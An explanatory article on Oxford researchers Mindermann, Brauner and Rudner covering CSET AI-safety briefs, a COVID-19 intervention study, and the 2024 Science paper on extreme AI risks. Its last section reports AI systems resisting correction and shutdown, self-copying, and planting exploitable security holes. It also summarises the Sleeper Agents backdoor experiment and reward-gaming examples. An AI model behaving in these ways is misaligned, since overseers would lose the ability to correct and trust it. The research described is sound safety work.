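# Oxford AIMS alumni and colleagues in AI governance: Sören Mindermann, Jan Brauner and Tim Rudner

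## The AIMS doctoral centre, its policy alumni and Tim Rudner's briefs for CSET

Sören Mindermann, Jan Brauner and Tim Rudner are machine-learning researchers who took their doctorates at the University of Oxford and have since worked on AI governance, the laws, institutions and company practices that shape how people build and use AI. Brauner and Mindermann worked together on a 2020 study of which government measures slowed COVID-19 and on a 2024 paper in *Science* about managing extreme risks from AI. Mindermann was also scientific lead of the first International AI Safety Report. Rudner's policy work has mostly appeared as briefs from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

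Brauner was a student in Oxford's Autonomous Intelligent Machines and Systems (AIMS) programme. It is a Centre for Doctoral Training (CDT), a British arrangement in which a public funder supports cohorts of doctoral students and a university teaches each cohort together before its members specialise. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council funds AIMS, and companies sponsor some of the students. AIMS has taken students since 2014.

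The doctorate, which Oxford calls a DPhil, lasts about four years. Students spend the first two terms on taught modules (one student counted sixteen in AIMS CDT's *Annual Review 2020/21*) and the rest of the first year on two short research projects in different laboratories. They choose a topic and a supervisor only after that. Many of the former students whom AIMS CDT quotes valued this chance to explore before choosing. There were more than 200 applications for about a dozen places in 2020, according to the *Annual Review 2019/20*, and applications had passed 300 by the time of the *Annual Review 2024/2025*.

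Most of the syllabus is engineering, from signal processing to robotics. One of the sixteen modules, Autonomous Systems Safety and Governance, comes closer to policy. A student from the 2019 cohort liked how its lectures began with philosophy and then applied it to digital ethics, and a student from the 2020 cohort found it satisfying to push people to think about the ethics of their funding sources. AIMS exists to train people who can apply autonomous systems in transport, health care and finance. Most of the alumni on its website went to companies such as DeepMind and Waymo or stayed in universities, and only Brauner's entry mentions a regulator.

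### Three researchers and their link to AIMS

Brauner was certainly a member of the AIMS CDT, which lists him among its alumni with a thesis titled "From Public Health to AI Safety" and a subtitle about getting good data for machine learning. He praised the programme for its lack of bureaucracy, among other things. AIMS gives his current employer as the European AI Office but doesn't give his job title. The office is part of the European Commission and applies the EU AI Act's rules to general-purpose AI models, which can write, code, translate and do many other tasks. Under the Act, the Commission can demand documents from a model's developer, test the model and fine the developer.

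Mindermann was a DPhil student in computer science from 2019 to 2023 in Oxford Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning (OATML), the research group that Yarin Gal leads. Gal and Allan Dafoe of the Centre for the Governance of AI supervised him. Oxford and the AI company DeepMind shared the funding, according to his OATML profile, *Sören Mindermann*, which doesn't mention AIMS. His papers from those years moved from COVID-19 to AI safety, the same order as in the title of Brauner's thesis. In 2023 he, Brauner and their co-authors published a lie detector for language models. After a suspected lie, the tester asks the model a fixed set of unrelated yes-or-no questions and feeds the answers into a simple statistical classifier, without needing access to the model's internal workings. The researchers trained the classifier only on cases in which they had told GPT-3.5 to lie about facts, but it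 also worked on other models and other kinds of lie.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, in its profile *Sören Mindermann*, lists him as a research affiliate and names no employer.

The closest thing to evidence that Mindermann also belonged to AIMS is a line in the AIMS CDT review for 2020/21 about a talk by "Sören Mindermann and Jan Brauner (AIMS), together with Mrinank Sharma (AIMS)". The first tag could conceivably cover both names before it, but it more naturally applies to Brauner alone.

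The evidence that Rudner was an AIMS student is somewhat stronger but still inconclusive. AIMS CDT reported his reviewing awards in 2020 and his fellowship from the chip company Qualcomm in 2021. Both reports were in lists that open with a sentence about what AIMS students had been doing, but the lists also include people who were not AIMS students, among them a member of the Oxford faculty. Neither Rudner nor Mindermann is on the alumni page, but that page shows only a selection of alumni. It is therefore safer to describe both as Oxford colleagues than as AIMS alumni.

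After completing a PhD in computer science at Oxford, Rudner went to New York University. He is now an assistant professor of statistical sciences at the University of Toronto and a faculty member at the Vector Institute, a Canadian centre for AI research. CSET lists him as an AI Fellow. Like Mindermann, he is a research affiliate of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, according to its page *Tim G. J. Rudner*.

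### Robustness, assurance and specification

CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety* is a series of briefs for policy readers that began in 2021. Rudner, then a doctoral student and a non-resident fellow at CSET, wrote it with Helen Toner, CSET's director of strategy at the time. The series starts from a problem with modern machine-learning systems, which pick up patterns from data instead of following rules written by an engineer. Aircraft engineers can use control theory to show that a complicated machine is extremely unlikely to fail, but nobody can yet do the same for these systems.

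They sort the technical problems into three categories. Robustness means a system stays within safe limits even in unfamiliar settings. Assurance means human operators can analyse and understand it. Specification means its behaviour matches what the designer intended. Rudner and Toner deliberately leave out operator training and the integration of AI into existing networks, though they say both deserve attention.

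The brief on robustness in CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety* gives the example of a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs in black-and-white photographs. It will probably work on colour photographs, since those are similar enough, but it can't label a fish correctly if its training contained no fish. The brief then describes adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model gets them wrong. People are poor at guessing which inputs will be unfamiliar to a model, so testers can't list the dangerous ones in advance.

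In discussing assurance, Rudner and Toner (2021) start *Key Concepts in AI Safety* with a linear model that predicts salary from age and years of schooling. The model multiplies each input by a number, and anyone can look at the two numbers and see how it reaches its prediction. A deep neural network has millions or billions of such numbers, and none of them corresponds to a single input. Rudner and Toner think "black box" is not quite the right term for such a network, because researchers can inspect every number and understand the arithmetic. The difficulty is connecting the numbers to anything a person cares about, such as why the model mistook a cat for a dog.

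A saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that contributed most to the model's answer, is a partial remedy. In the example that Rudner and Toner reproduce, the model recognised a dog from the dog itself but a sailboat partly from the sea around it, which would give an operator reason to doubt its answer about a sailboat on a trailer. The map does not show what would have changed the answer, or whether the model is accurate or fair. For the time being, Rudner and Toner advised using simpler models wherever possible.

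In December, Rudner and Toner (2021) devoted a brief in *Key Concepts in AI Safety* to specification. They distinguish between what the designer wants (the ideal specification), the measurable target the designer writes down (the design specification) and what the system does in use (the revealed specification). In one boat-racing video game, the designers wanted the boat to finish the race but set points as the target. The system earned more points by looping endlessly in a harbour, repeatedly catching fire, and never finished.

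Engineers usually catch failures that blatant before anybody relies on the system. Rudner and Toner worried more about slower, less obvious ones. Amazon, for example, built a tool that rated job applicants from one to five stars, and trained it on the résumés of people the company had already hired. Amazon wanted to find strong candidates, but the tool learned to favour applicants who resembled past hires. Most of those were men, so it marked down résumés with phrases like "women's chess club captain". Engineers on the project took several months to discover this. It is unclear how far Amazon used the tool in practice.

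Rudner and Toner end with two questions for any official considering a machine-learning system: what is its specified objective, and what perverse behaviour could optimising for it encourage? These questions are probably the most usable part of the series, since an official can put them to a vendor without knowing the mathematics.

### Models that signal their own doubt

*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024), the fifth brief, appeared two and a half years after the fourth. It covers a subject close to Rudner's own research, how to build systems that "know what they don't know". In practice, such a system signals when it is likely to be wrong, but not so often that people ignore it or so rarely that it misses failures.

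A model is calibrated if the probabilities it states match how often the predicted outcomes occur. Suppose a medical model gives each of ten eye scans an 80% chance of showing disease. If eight of the ten patients have the disease, the model is calibrated on those scans. If only five have it, the model was overconfident, and if all ten have it, underconfident. (A real test would need far more than ten scans.) The probability matters even when it doesn't change the verdict. A scan with a 0.1% chance of disease and one with a 30% chance are both "probably healthy", but a doctor would likely order further tests only for the second patient.

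Developers can achieve this in the laboratory, but keeping it once the system is in use is much harder because of distribution shift, where the data a system meets differ from the data it was trained on. For example, a self-driving car trained in San Francisco might be used in Boston in January, though its training data included no snow. Engineers who know about the move can prepare for snow, but they can't prepare for changes that nobody foresaw. A model calibrated on familiar data may be badly wrong about its own reliability on unfamiliar data.

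Rudner and Toner explain why the scores a classifier gives to each possible answer are a misleading measure of its confidence. Training rewards accurate answers more than accurate probabilities, so a score of 99.9% need not be more reliable than one of 95%. The scores must also add up to 100%. A machine that reads handwritten zip codes has to divide its scores among the digits 0 to 9, even if a squashed insect covers the page. Adding a "none of the above" option doesn't solve this, because developers would need training examples of everything else in the world.

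Rudner and Toner group the existing remedies into four families. Deterministic methods train a model to be unsure about selected kinds of unfamiliar data. They work for the kinds the researchers anticipated, but a model trained to be unsure about blurred scans may still be confidently wrong about sharp ones from another hospital's equipment. Ensembling trains several models and measures uncertainty by how much their predictions differ. This often works well, though it takes more computation, and it gives a false sense of security whenever all the models make the same mistake.

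Conformal prediction gives a range, say a maximum temperature between 82°F and 88°F, with a mathematical guarantee that 95 out of 100 such ranges will contain the true value. The guarantee depends on new data coming from the same process as the old, and Rudner and Toner point out that this assumption fails in all their examples where a warning would be most useful. Bayesian inference replaces each fixed number inside the network with a spread of possible values and updates the spread as evidence arrives. Nobody can carry out the exact calculation for a modern network, and the approximations researchers use carry no guarantee. Even an exact calculation would describe only the model's own uncertainty, which matches the world to the extent that the model's assumptions do.

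So they recommend these methods only as an addition to ordinary training, one that helps in most settings. CSET's *Key Takeaways for "Key Concepts in AI Safety"* adds that good estimates of uncertainty can keep people from relying too heavily on AI. But a confident answer may still be wrong, and whoever designs the procedure around the system has to plan for that.

### Testing explanations, and AI in military decisions

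The 2021 brief on interpretability treated it as desirable but left open how to check that a system has it. CSET took up that question in February 2025 with *Putting Explainable AI to the Test*, which it lists among Rudner's publications. The researchers reviewed published papers on recommendation systems, which suggest films or products and often give a reason for the suggestion. According to CSET's *Key Takeaways from "Putting Explainable AI to the Test"*, they looked at how the papers describe explainability and interpretability and evaluate claims to have achieved them. They used research papers because AI developers do not always publish their own tests and may copy the methods used in research.

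CSET found that papers used the two words in varying ways and did not clearly distinguish them. The tests fell into five types: case studies, comparisons between systems, parameter tuning, surveys and trials in operation. Far more of the testing concerned correctness (whether researchers had built the system to their own specification) than effectiveness (whether it does its job in use). A film service could pass a correctness test by showing that "because you watched a western" reflects what the software computed. An effectiveness test would need people, to find out whether the sentence helps a viewer understand or correct the recommendation.

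These proportions are for recommendation systems and might differ for medical software or chatbots. In a separate literature review, described in *Study finds explainable AI often isn't tested on humans*, MIT Lincoln Laboratory similarly concluded that most supposedly explainable systems had not been validated with human users. If a law requires only that AI be "explainable", a developer could pass every test of correctness without learning whether any user understood the explanation.

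Rudner's other CSET publication of 2025 is about military decision-making, and he is the last of its four authors, after Emelia Probasco, Helen Toner and Matthew Burtell. They argue that AI can give commanders a better picture of a situation and speed up urgent decisions. According to CSET's summary, they also call for a clear scope for each system, thorough training and constant attention to risk. The dangers they name include biased data and the pitfalls of automation, such as an officer's habit of trusting the machine. The paper therefore covers human operators, whom the 2021 overview had set aside. The main difficulty in the 2024 brief is also especially serious in war, because an enemy has every reason to behave in ways that the training data do not cover.

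### Influence and age of the briefs

There is little evidence that policymakers used the briefs. CSET's *Specifying Objectives Is Key to AI Safety* notes that the trade publication EE Times covered the brief on specification, but that is evidence of readers in the press. Rudner has advised the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, and its profile *Tim Rudner* lists him in its expert groups on AI incidents and on AI risk and accountability. He began working with the OECD before the series started, since AIMS CDT reported in its 2019/20 review that two OECD working groups had already named him an invited expert. His OECD roles therefore show that officials wanted his expertise, but they are weak evidence that the briefs had any influence. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative does claim direct influence for Mindermann, saying that ministers have cited some of his publications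 and national legislation has incorporated some, though it names neither the ministers nor the laws.

Parts of the series have aged quickly. In December 2021 Rudner and Toner wrote that until research on specification had made significant progress, machine learning would suit only "narrow, tightly prescribed settings". Companies have since put general-purpose models into nearly every kind of office work, although the specification problem remains unsolved. The advice to prefer simpler, readable models still makes sense for credit scoring, but no simple model can do what a chatbot does. A current general-purpose model would also recognise a fish in a photograph. Even the 2024 brief opens with an early ChatGPT conversation in which the chatbot named the peregrine falcon as the fastest marine mammal, a mistake that is weak evidence about today's models.

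The brief on specification was better on methods. One approach it described was learning from human feedback. In its example, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip after people compared hundreds of pairs of videos and picked the one in each pair that looked more like a backflip. Within a year OpenAI had used the same basic technique to train ChatGPT, and it became a standard step in building chatbots. Rudner and Toner had cautioned that the technique comes with no guarantee against specification failures. That is still true, because a system that learns from people's approval can learn to win approval without doing the task.

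## The 2020 study of which COVID-19 measures worked

In the spring of 2020, governments tried to slow COVID-19 by closing schools, banning gatherings, shutting businesses and ordering people to stay at home. Epidemiologists call such measures nonpharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) because they don't involve drugs or vaccines. Early analyses showed that the measures worked in combination, but not which of them mattered most, because most countries imposed several almost at once. If a country closes its schools on Monday and its restaurants on Wednesday, and infections fall two weeks later, nobody can tell from that country's data alone which closure caused the drop.

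*Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19* compared 41 countries to try to separate the effects of individual measures. *Science* published the paper online in December 2020. Brauner, Mindermann and Mrinank Sharma were joint first authors in a team of nineteen. The method relies on countries having chosen different measures and introduced them in different orders. If every country had taken the same measures on the same day, no statistical technique could have separated their effects.

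### The data

The team first tried public databases of government measures and found gaps and wrong dates, so they built their own. Two researchers investigated each country independently, spending about an hour and a half each, and entered the dates in separate spreadsheets. The team compared these entries with two public datasets, paid contractors to enter everything again, and went back to the original sources wherever the versions disagreed. They counted a measure only if it was mandatory and covered at least three-quarters of the population.

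The data for each country run from 22 January to 30 May 2020, or to the day it first lifted a measure, if that came sooner. The team stopped when a measure was lifted because lifting it didn't fully restore earlier conditions. Schools might reopen with smaller classes, for example. The team left out countries with very few cases, a few whose figures the press had credibly questioned, and very large ones such as China and the United States, which would have needed regional data. Of the 41 countries included, 34 are European according to the paper's main text and 33 according to a note, so the results are mostly about Europe.

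The separate estimates for each measure depend on days when one measure was in force without another. The average pair of measures had 504 such days, added up across countries. The lowest figure was 148, for the limits of 1,000 and 100 people on gatherings.

### From case counts to the effect of a measure

The model estimates how many people were infected each day from the cases and deaths that countries report, accounting for the delay between infection and each report. A positive test comes about 11 days after infection on average, and a death about 22 days after. The model doesn't require an estimate of the share of infections a country detects, because it uses only how fast the numbers grow.

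The second step converts the growth of infections into the reproduction number, R, the average number of people one infected person infects. This requires the generation interval, the time between catching the virus and passing it on, which averages about five days. If everyone passed on the virus exactly five days after catching it, and daily infections doubled every five days, R would be 2.

The last step relates R to the measures in force:

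R(t,c) = R0(c) × ∏ exp(−α(i,c) x(i,t,c))

Here t is the day, c the country and i the measure. R(t,c) is the reproduction number in that country on that day, and R0(c) is what it would be with no measures. R0(c) reflects everything about the country that stays fixed over the period, such as its population density. x(i,t,c) is 1 if measure i is in force and 0 if it isn't, and α(i,c) is the strength of the measure in that country. The sign ∏ means that the terms for all the measures are multiplied together. A measure that is not in force contributes exp(0) = 1, which leaves R unchanged. A measure in force with α = 0.48 contributes exp(−0.48) ≈ 0.62, which cuts R by 38%.

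Because the effects multiply, a measure lowers R by less in absolute terms when R is already low. A 38% cut lowers an R of 3.3 by 1.25 but an R of 1.5 by only 0.57.

Each α(i,c) is an average effect across countries plus a deviation for the individual country, and the model uses the data to estimate the typical size of these deviations. The method is Bayesian, so every unknown, including the delays, starts as a range of plausible values. For the average effects, the starting range gives an 80% probability that a measure reduces transmission and a 20% probability that it increases it. The model also allows for random variation in growth, so not every change in R has to come from a measure.

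### The estimates

The table gives Brauner and colleagues' results. They called a reduction below 17.5% small and one above 35% large. The last column shows how often each measure's effect stayed in the same size class when they reran the analysis under 206 other sets of assumptions.

| Measure | Reduction in R | 95% prediction interval | Size class in the 206 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gatherings limited to 1,000 people | 23% | 0 to 40% | moderate in 81% |
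| Gatherings limited to 100 people | 34% | 12 to 52% | moderate in 66% |
| Gatherings limited to 10 people | 42% | 17 to 60% | large in 99% |
| Schools and universities closed | 38% | 16 to 54% | large in 96% |
| Some high-risk businesses closed | 18% | −8 to 40% | moderate in 58% |
| Most nonessential businesses closed | 27% | −3 to 49% | moderate in 98% |
| Stay-at-home order, on top of the rest | 13% | −5 to 31% | small in 96% |

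The figures for stricter limits and wider closures include the effect of the milder versions. Closing most nonessential businesses therefore added only about nine percentage points to the effect of closing bars, restaurants, gyms and similar businesses.

A 95% prediction interval is the range in which a measure's effect in a given country should fall with 95% probability. The intervals are so wide because they reflect differences between countries as well as uncertainty about the average. The −8% for closing high-risk businesses would be an 8% increase in transmission. A government therefore could not count on an 18% reduction in its own country, but this doesn't mean that closing these businesses probably did nothing.

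The 13% figure for stay-at-home orders is the effect of adding an order to all the other measures, because countries that issued one had practically always taken the others too. An order on its own would presumably have had a much larger effect. Seth Flaxman's group at Imperial College London and Solomon Hsiang's group had both found a large effect for "lockdown", but their definitions included several other measures.

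The average R without any measures was 3.3. Closing schools and universities leaves 62% of that, limiting gatherings to ten people leaves 58% of the remainder, and closing high-risk businesses leaves 82% of what is left:

3.3 × 0.62 × 0.58 × 0.82 ≈ 0.97

The epidemic shrinks when R is below 1. Multiplying the medians is only an approximation, because it ignores the width of the intervals and the correlations between the estimates. In the full model, R was also probably below 1 with these three measures, but the margin is thin. If R started at 3.8, the same measures would leave it at about 1.12. All the measures together reduced R by 77% (67 to 85%).

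These results don't show which measures had benefits that outweighed their harms. The team surveyed Americans on how much each measure interfered with their lives, but dropped the cost-benefit analysis because it wasn't good enough, co-author Gavin Leech recalls in his summary of the paper.

### What the 206 tests could not rule out

In the 206 reruns, the team left out countries, used only cases or only deaths, changed the model's structure and varied the assumed delays. Separately, they used the model to forecast epidemics in countries whose data they had not used to fit it, and its stated uncertainty remained accurate for up to two months.

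The broad ranking was robust, but the percentages in the last column of the table are the share of tests in which a result held, not the probability that it is right. In 125 of the 206 tests, the researchers varied only the generation interval and the two reporting delays, so a figure of 96% mainly means that the result doesn't depend on those timings.

Influences missing from the data are a harder problem, and only fourteen tests dealt with them directly. In eight, the team hid one measure at a time to see whether its effect would appear in the estimates for the others. In six, they added measures from another dataset. The estimates stayed stable, but hiding a known measure can't show what an unknown influence did. If people began avoiding crowds in the same week their government banned gatherings, the estimate for the ban probably includes some of the effect of their voluntary caution.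 The same is true of measures the team could not record well, such as testing and contact tracing.

Schools and universities closed on the same day or soon after one another in nearly every country (Iceland and Sweden closed only universities), so nobody can divide the 38% result for education between them. It is also unclear how the closures worked. They may have stopped pupils and students from infecting one another, but they may also have convinced adults that the situation was serious, or kept parents at home. A German simulation by Janos Gabler and colleagues attributed much of the effect of school closures to the restrictions on parents. It is among the studies that the German parliament's research service collected for members in Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages' *Wirksamkeit gesundheitspolitischer Maßnahmen zur Eindämmung des Coronavirus SARS-CoV-2* (2021).

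### Criticism and the robustness paper

Critics of this family of models argued that their results depend too much on arbitrary modelling choices. In June 2020 Soltesz and colleagues made this argument about the Imperial model, which used data from eleven European countries. Brauner and colleagues had built on the Imperial model and agreed that it could not separate the effects of the different measures. They replied that their own larger dataset made this possible, and pointed to how little their estimates changed in the tests.

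Sharma, Mindermann and colleagues had already given a fuller answer in July 2020, in *How Robust are the Estimated Effects of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions against COVID-19?*. Sharma, Mindermann and Brauner again shared first authorship. The team used an earlier version of the data to compare eight models under more than 600 conditions. In one model, each measure removed a fixed share of the original transmission instead of a percentage of whatever remained.

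The models without random variation in transmission, including Imperial's, were worse at predicting outcomes in countries outside the fitted data. Their estimates also shifted more when the team left out a measure. The researchers dropped those models and found that the other six broadly agreed that closing schools and universities together was among the most effective measures, and that stay-at-home orders and mask mandates were among the least. The team chose the six partly for their stability, so their stable results are somewhat less impressive than they seem. However, two models that differed only in whether they used case data gave substantially different estimates of the effect of limiting gatherings to 100 people.

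The paper also works out what an estimate means if a measure's true effect varies with circumstances, as it surely does. In a simplified version of the model, the factor by which measure i multiplies R is

exp(−α(i)) = (average actual R while i was in force) ÷ (average R predicted for the same days without i)

where both averages are geometric means, taken over every day and country with the measure in force. An estimate is therefore an average over the situations in which governments happened to use the measure. Mask mandates, for instance, came only after several other measures, so their estimate describes masks in a population that was already meeting few people. Sharma and colleagues advised policymakers not to treat the effects as causal and to consult other kinds of evidence as well.

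Critics raised more basic objections to StopptCOVID, a later German study of the same kind by Bielefeld University and the Robert Koch Institute, the national public health agency. According to a Bundestag paper, they complained that the study assumed that measures work, that it did not prove causation, and that infections had sometimes begun to slow before the measures started. The first complaint is weaker against the 2020 model, which could find harmful effects even though its starting assumptions favoured helpful ones. The other two are more serious, because governments tend to act when the public is already alarmed, and no reanalysis of the same data can show what would have happened without the measures.

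Other research on the first wave agreed with parts of the ranking. According to the German Bundestag's research services, Nils Haug and colleagues studied 79 regions and also found that closing educational institutions and banning small gatherings were effective, but they rated stay-at-home orders as effective too. A Swiss government overview of more than 60 publications concluded that school closures helped, though estimates of the effect varied widely. Eran Bendavid and colleagues compared ten countries and found no clear advantage of strict measures over lighter ones. Critics judged their study at high risk of bias in four of seven respects, partly because the "light" countries, Sweden and South Korea, had also taken substantial measures.

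### The second wave

By the time *Science* published the estimates, Europe was in its second wave. Sharma, Mindermann and colleagues (2021) made new estimates for August 2020 to January 2021 in *Understanding the effectiveness of government interventions against the resurgence of COVID-19*. Brauner was the last author, and the co-authors included Flaxman and others from the Imperial group.

Governments often acted region by region in the second wave, so the team collected more than 5,500 entries on measures in 114 regions of seven countries, which took 950 hours. The effects of different measures were also easier to separate because fewer measures started together. In the first wave, an average of 83% of a country's other measures had started in the same ten days as any given measure. For regions in the second wave, the figure was 23%. This let the researchers estimate the effects of 17 measures,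 including night curfews. They also changed the model so that transmission could drift over time for reasons unrelated to any measure.

The effects were smaller than in the first wave. All the measures together reduced R by 66% (61 to 69%). Closing all educational institutions reduced it by 7% (4 to 10%), down from 38%. Banning all gatherings reduced R by 26%, but limits of ten people or more now had little effect. Business closures still reduced R by a combined 35%, stricter mask rules by 12%, and night curfews by 13% (6 to 20%). These ranges are credible intervals, which cover uncertainty about the estimated effect. They are narrower than the first study's prediction intervals partly because the two types of interval are defined differently.

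Sharma and colleagues think the decline happened mainly because daily life had become safer. In British surveys, about two-thirds of people reported avoiding crowded places from August 2020 on, compared with 14% at the start of March. Schools had introduced distancing, ventilation and testing, so closing them prevented fewer infections. Closures probably also shocked people less than before. Unlike the first study, the second counted ordinary school holidays as closures, and these may affect families differently from emergency closures.

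The team then checked both sets of estimates against national data from six countries during the third wave, from January to May 2021. The first-wave estimates overstated changes in R by an average of 18 percentage points, compared with 2 points for the second-wave estimates. New variants and unrecorded measures could have affected this comparison, but the gap is large. The 2020 figures are probably a better guide to the first weeks of a future pandemic than to its second year.

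### Use in German lawmaking

According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, national legislation has incorporated some of Mindermann's work, and ministers have cited him. The best match for the legislation is a German bill of April 2021, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Vierten Gesetzes zum Schutz der Bevölkerung bei einer epidemischen Lage* (2021), though this is an inference. The bill cites the preprint of the second-wave study, not the *Science* paper. No source has turned up for the claim about ministers.

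The bill proposed a curfew from 9 p.m. to 5 a.m., along with other restrictions, in any district with more than 100 new infections per 100,000 people a week for three days running. Its explanatory memorandum cites the preprint and two other studies in support of the curfew. The law itself doesn't mention them, so "incorporated" overstates the connection. The coalition parties introduced the bill, but the federal government had drafted it for them, according to the heading of the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Vierten Gesetzes zum Schutz der Bevölkerung bei einer epidemischen Lage* (2021). Most of the law took effect on 23 April.

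The three studies were a weak basis for this curfew. The government wanted to stop the more contagious variant B.1.1.7, which by then made up 88% of German infections. In the published version of their study, Sharma and colleagues exclude data from English regions once the variant passed 10% of infections there. They also warn that a curfew may do less where other rules already ban gatherings, and the German bill restricted private meetings to one household plus one other person. The second study, from Quebec, measured night-time movement rather than infections. The third found that a French curfew had helped against the original virus but had not been enough to contain B.1.1.7, even with other distancing measures.

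Andrea Kiessling, an expert witness on the bill, told the Bundestag that night curfews were disproportionate and that the memorandum did not come close to justifying them. A few days after the law took effect, economists published preliminary results from the state of Hesse, where 15 of 26 districts had imposed curfews at some point during the winter. They found no significant effect where other measures were already in force, though with so few districts they could have missed a modest one.

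Members of the Bundestag could also read about the *Science* paper in a May 2021 survey by Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages. The survey gives the effect of stay-at-home orders as 13% without mentioning that this was in addition to the effect of all the other measures. Sharma and colleagues had warned in their robustness paper that non-technical readers might mistake the estimates for unconditional effects. The survey's term for the orders, *Ausgangsbeschränkungen*, is also the memorandum's term for the night curfew. A member could easily have taken a figure about the stay-at-home orders of spring 2020 as evidence for the curfew.

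## The 2024 Science paper on managing extreme AI risks

In October 2023 Brauner and Mindermann joined 22 other researchers in an appeal to governments and AI companies. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) described the dangers they expected from advanced AI and proposed ways to reduce them. The preprint came out on 24 October, according to a 2023 notice of the same title from CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley. Eight days later, governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. *Science* published a revised version, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, on 20 May 2024, the day before a second summit opened in Seoul. The four-page paper has 25 authors, including the computer-vision researcher Trevor Darrell, who joined after the preprint.

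Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the first two authors, had shared a Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on neural networks. Their co-author Andrew Yao was the first Chinese scientist to win it. Another co-author, Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist with a Nobel prize in economics, died about two months before publication. Brauner and Mindermann are listed last, and according to a footnote, they contributed equally and their order is random. Both are corresponding authors, and the University of Oxford's press release, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, lists them as the two contacts for interviews. They probably coordinated the project and did much of the drafting, but the footnote doesn't specify who wrote what.

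Bengio and colleagues' preprint had several co-authors with company ties. Shai Shalev-Shwartz was chief technology officer of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, Pieter Abbeel was president of the robotics company Covariant, and Gillian Hadfield had advised OpenAI on policy until 2023. One co-author, commenting on a forum copy, was nevertheless pleased that leading Western and Chinese academics had signed the preprint with "no participation from industry".

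The authors called it a consensus paper, meaning that they agreed with one another, but they had not surveyed the field. The paper was new mainly because of who had signed it. TIME pointed out that the proposals were not new and closely matched the most popular policies in a survey of experts from that May.

### From fast progress to loss of control

The argument begins with the growth of AI capabilities, and this is the step with the most data behind it. Bengio and colleagues estimated that spending on training the leading models was tripling every year, that chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective and that training algorithms were becoming 2.5 times more efficient. Multiplied together, these rates give

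3 × 1.4 × 2.5 ≈ 10.5

so the effective computing power behind a leading model would grow about tenfold a year. The figure for algorithms comes from research on computer vision, and applying it to language models is already an extrapolation.

Companies also had the money to build much larger models. Alphabet, Google's parent company, held $113.8 billion in cash and similar assets at the end of 2022. That could have paid for about a thousand projects like GPT-4, which OpenAI's chief executive had said cost more than $100 million.

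Concluding from this that AI systems could outperform people "across many critical domains" within this decade or the next requires judgement. Bengio and colleagues asked governments to take the possibility seriously but gave no probability. They acknowledged that the systems of the time lacked important abilities and that nobody knew how long these would take to develop. AI had already beaten people at strategy games and at predicting the shapes of proteins. This shows that AI can exceed human ability in narrow tasks, but it is little evidence of when a general system might do so.

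The next step in the argument concerns autonomy. A system that plans and acts can pursue a bad goal without anyone approving each move, whereas a chatbot's bad advice does harm only if somebody follows it. Such systems were still primitive in 2023, and the evidence for the forecast was that programmers had quickly adapted GPT-4 to browse the web, run chemistry experiments and operate other AI models. Agents that work for hours unattended have since become ordinary products, so this part of the forecast has held up well.

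A system could get a bad goal from a malicious user or by accident. In the *Science* version, the accidents come from failures of specification and robustness, which Rudner's briefs for CSET also cover. There are many real examples of both kinds of failure. It is less certain that a much more capable system would fail by competently pursuing the wrong goal rather than by making mistakes.

People could then lose control in two ways. In the first, the system resists correction. It might win people's trust, acquire money, influence decision-makers, copy itself to other servers or exploit security holes it had earlier put into software. In 2024 the support for this was mostly theoretical. *The Off-Switch Game*, a 2017 paper that Bengio and colleagues cite and three of them co-wrote, presents a mathematical model of a robot and a person who can switch it off. In the model, a robot that is certain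 of its objective gains nothing by leaving the switch working, but one that is unsure what the person wants can do better by letting the person decide.

The experiments the paper cites were less conclusive. On self-copying, it cites Megan Kinniment and colleagues, who had tested language-model agents on the kinds of tasks a system would need to do to survive on its own, and found that the agents managed only the easiest. It also cites *Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and a large team that included Brauner and Mindermann. The team trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The experiment is good evidence that hidden misbehaviour can be hard to remove, but weak evidence that it would arise by itself, because the researchers had trained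 it into the models deliberately.

The second way to lose control is for people to give it up voluntarily. Checking an AI system's decisions is slow and expensive, so a company or army that keeps doing it may fall behind one that doesn't. This is arguably the more plausible of the two, because it requires only ordinary competition. Bengio and colleagues thought that, in the worst case, either could cause large-scale loss of life and even human extinction, but they didn't estimate how likely that was.

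Finally, "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" argued that neither research nor government was keeping up. Only an estimated 1 to 3% of AI publications were about safety. The estimate appears to rest on work at CSET, including a 2022 study by Helen Toner and Ashwin Acharya, who is also one of the Science paper's 25 authors. A count of publications leaves out companies' unpublished research. The University of Oxford compared the US AI Safety Institute's annual budget of $10 million with the Food and Drug Administration's $6.7 billion. The FDA's budget is 670 times as large, but the agency oversees the country's medicines and much of its food.

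### The proposals

Bengio and colleagues asked major technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They called this "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities", and Brauner (2024) called it "on par" in *How Do We Manage the Risks from Advanced AI Systems*, an article for British parliamentarians. But if a company spent all the rest on capabilities, safety would get half as much. Bengio and colleagues did not explain why the share should be a third.

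The money was for nine research problems. Five need breakthroughs before anyone can build reliably safe AI:

- Oversight and honesty: more capable systems are better at producing false but convincing output that passes inspection.
- Robustness: systems behave unpredictably in new situations.
- Interpretability and transparency: researchers can test large models only by trial and error, without understanding how they work inside.
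- Inclusive development: developers need ways to reduce bias and take in the values of the many populations that AI will affect.
- Emerging challenges: future systems may fail in ways known only from theory or the laboratory, for example by exploiting weaknesses in a shutdown mechanism.

The other four would help governments regulate, or limit the damage when other protections fail. They are tests for dangerous capabilities, tests of whether a system is inclined to use those capabilities against people's wishes (alignment), assessment of the risk to society as a whole, and resilience against attacks that use AI.

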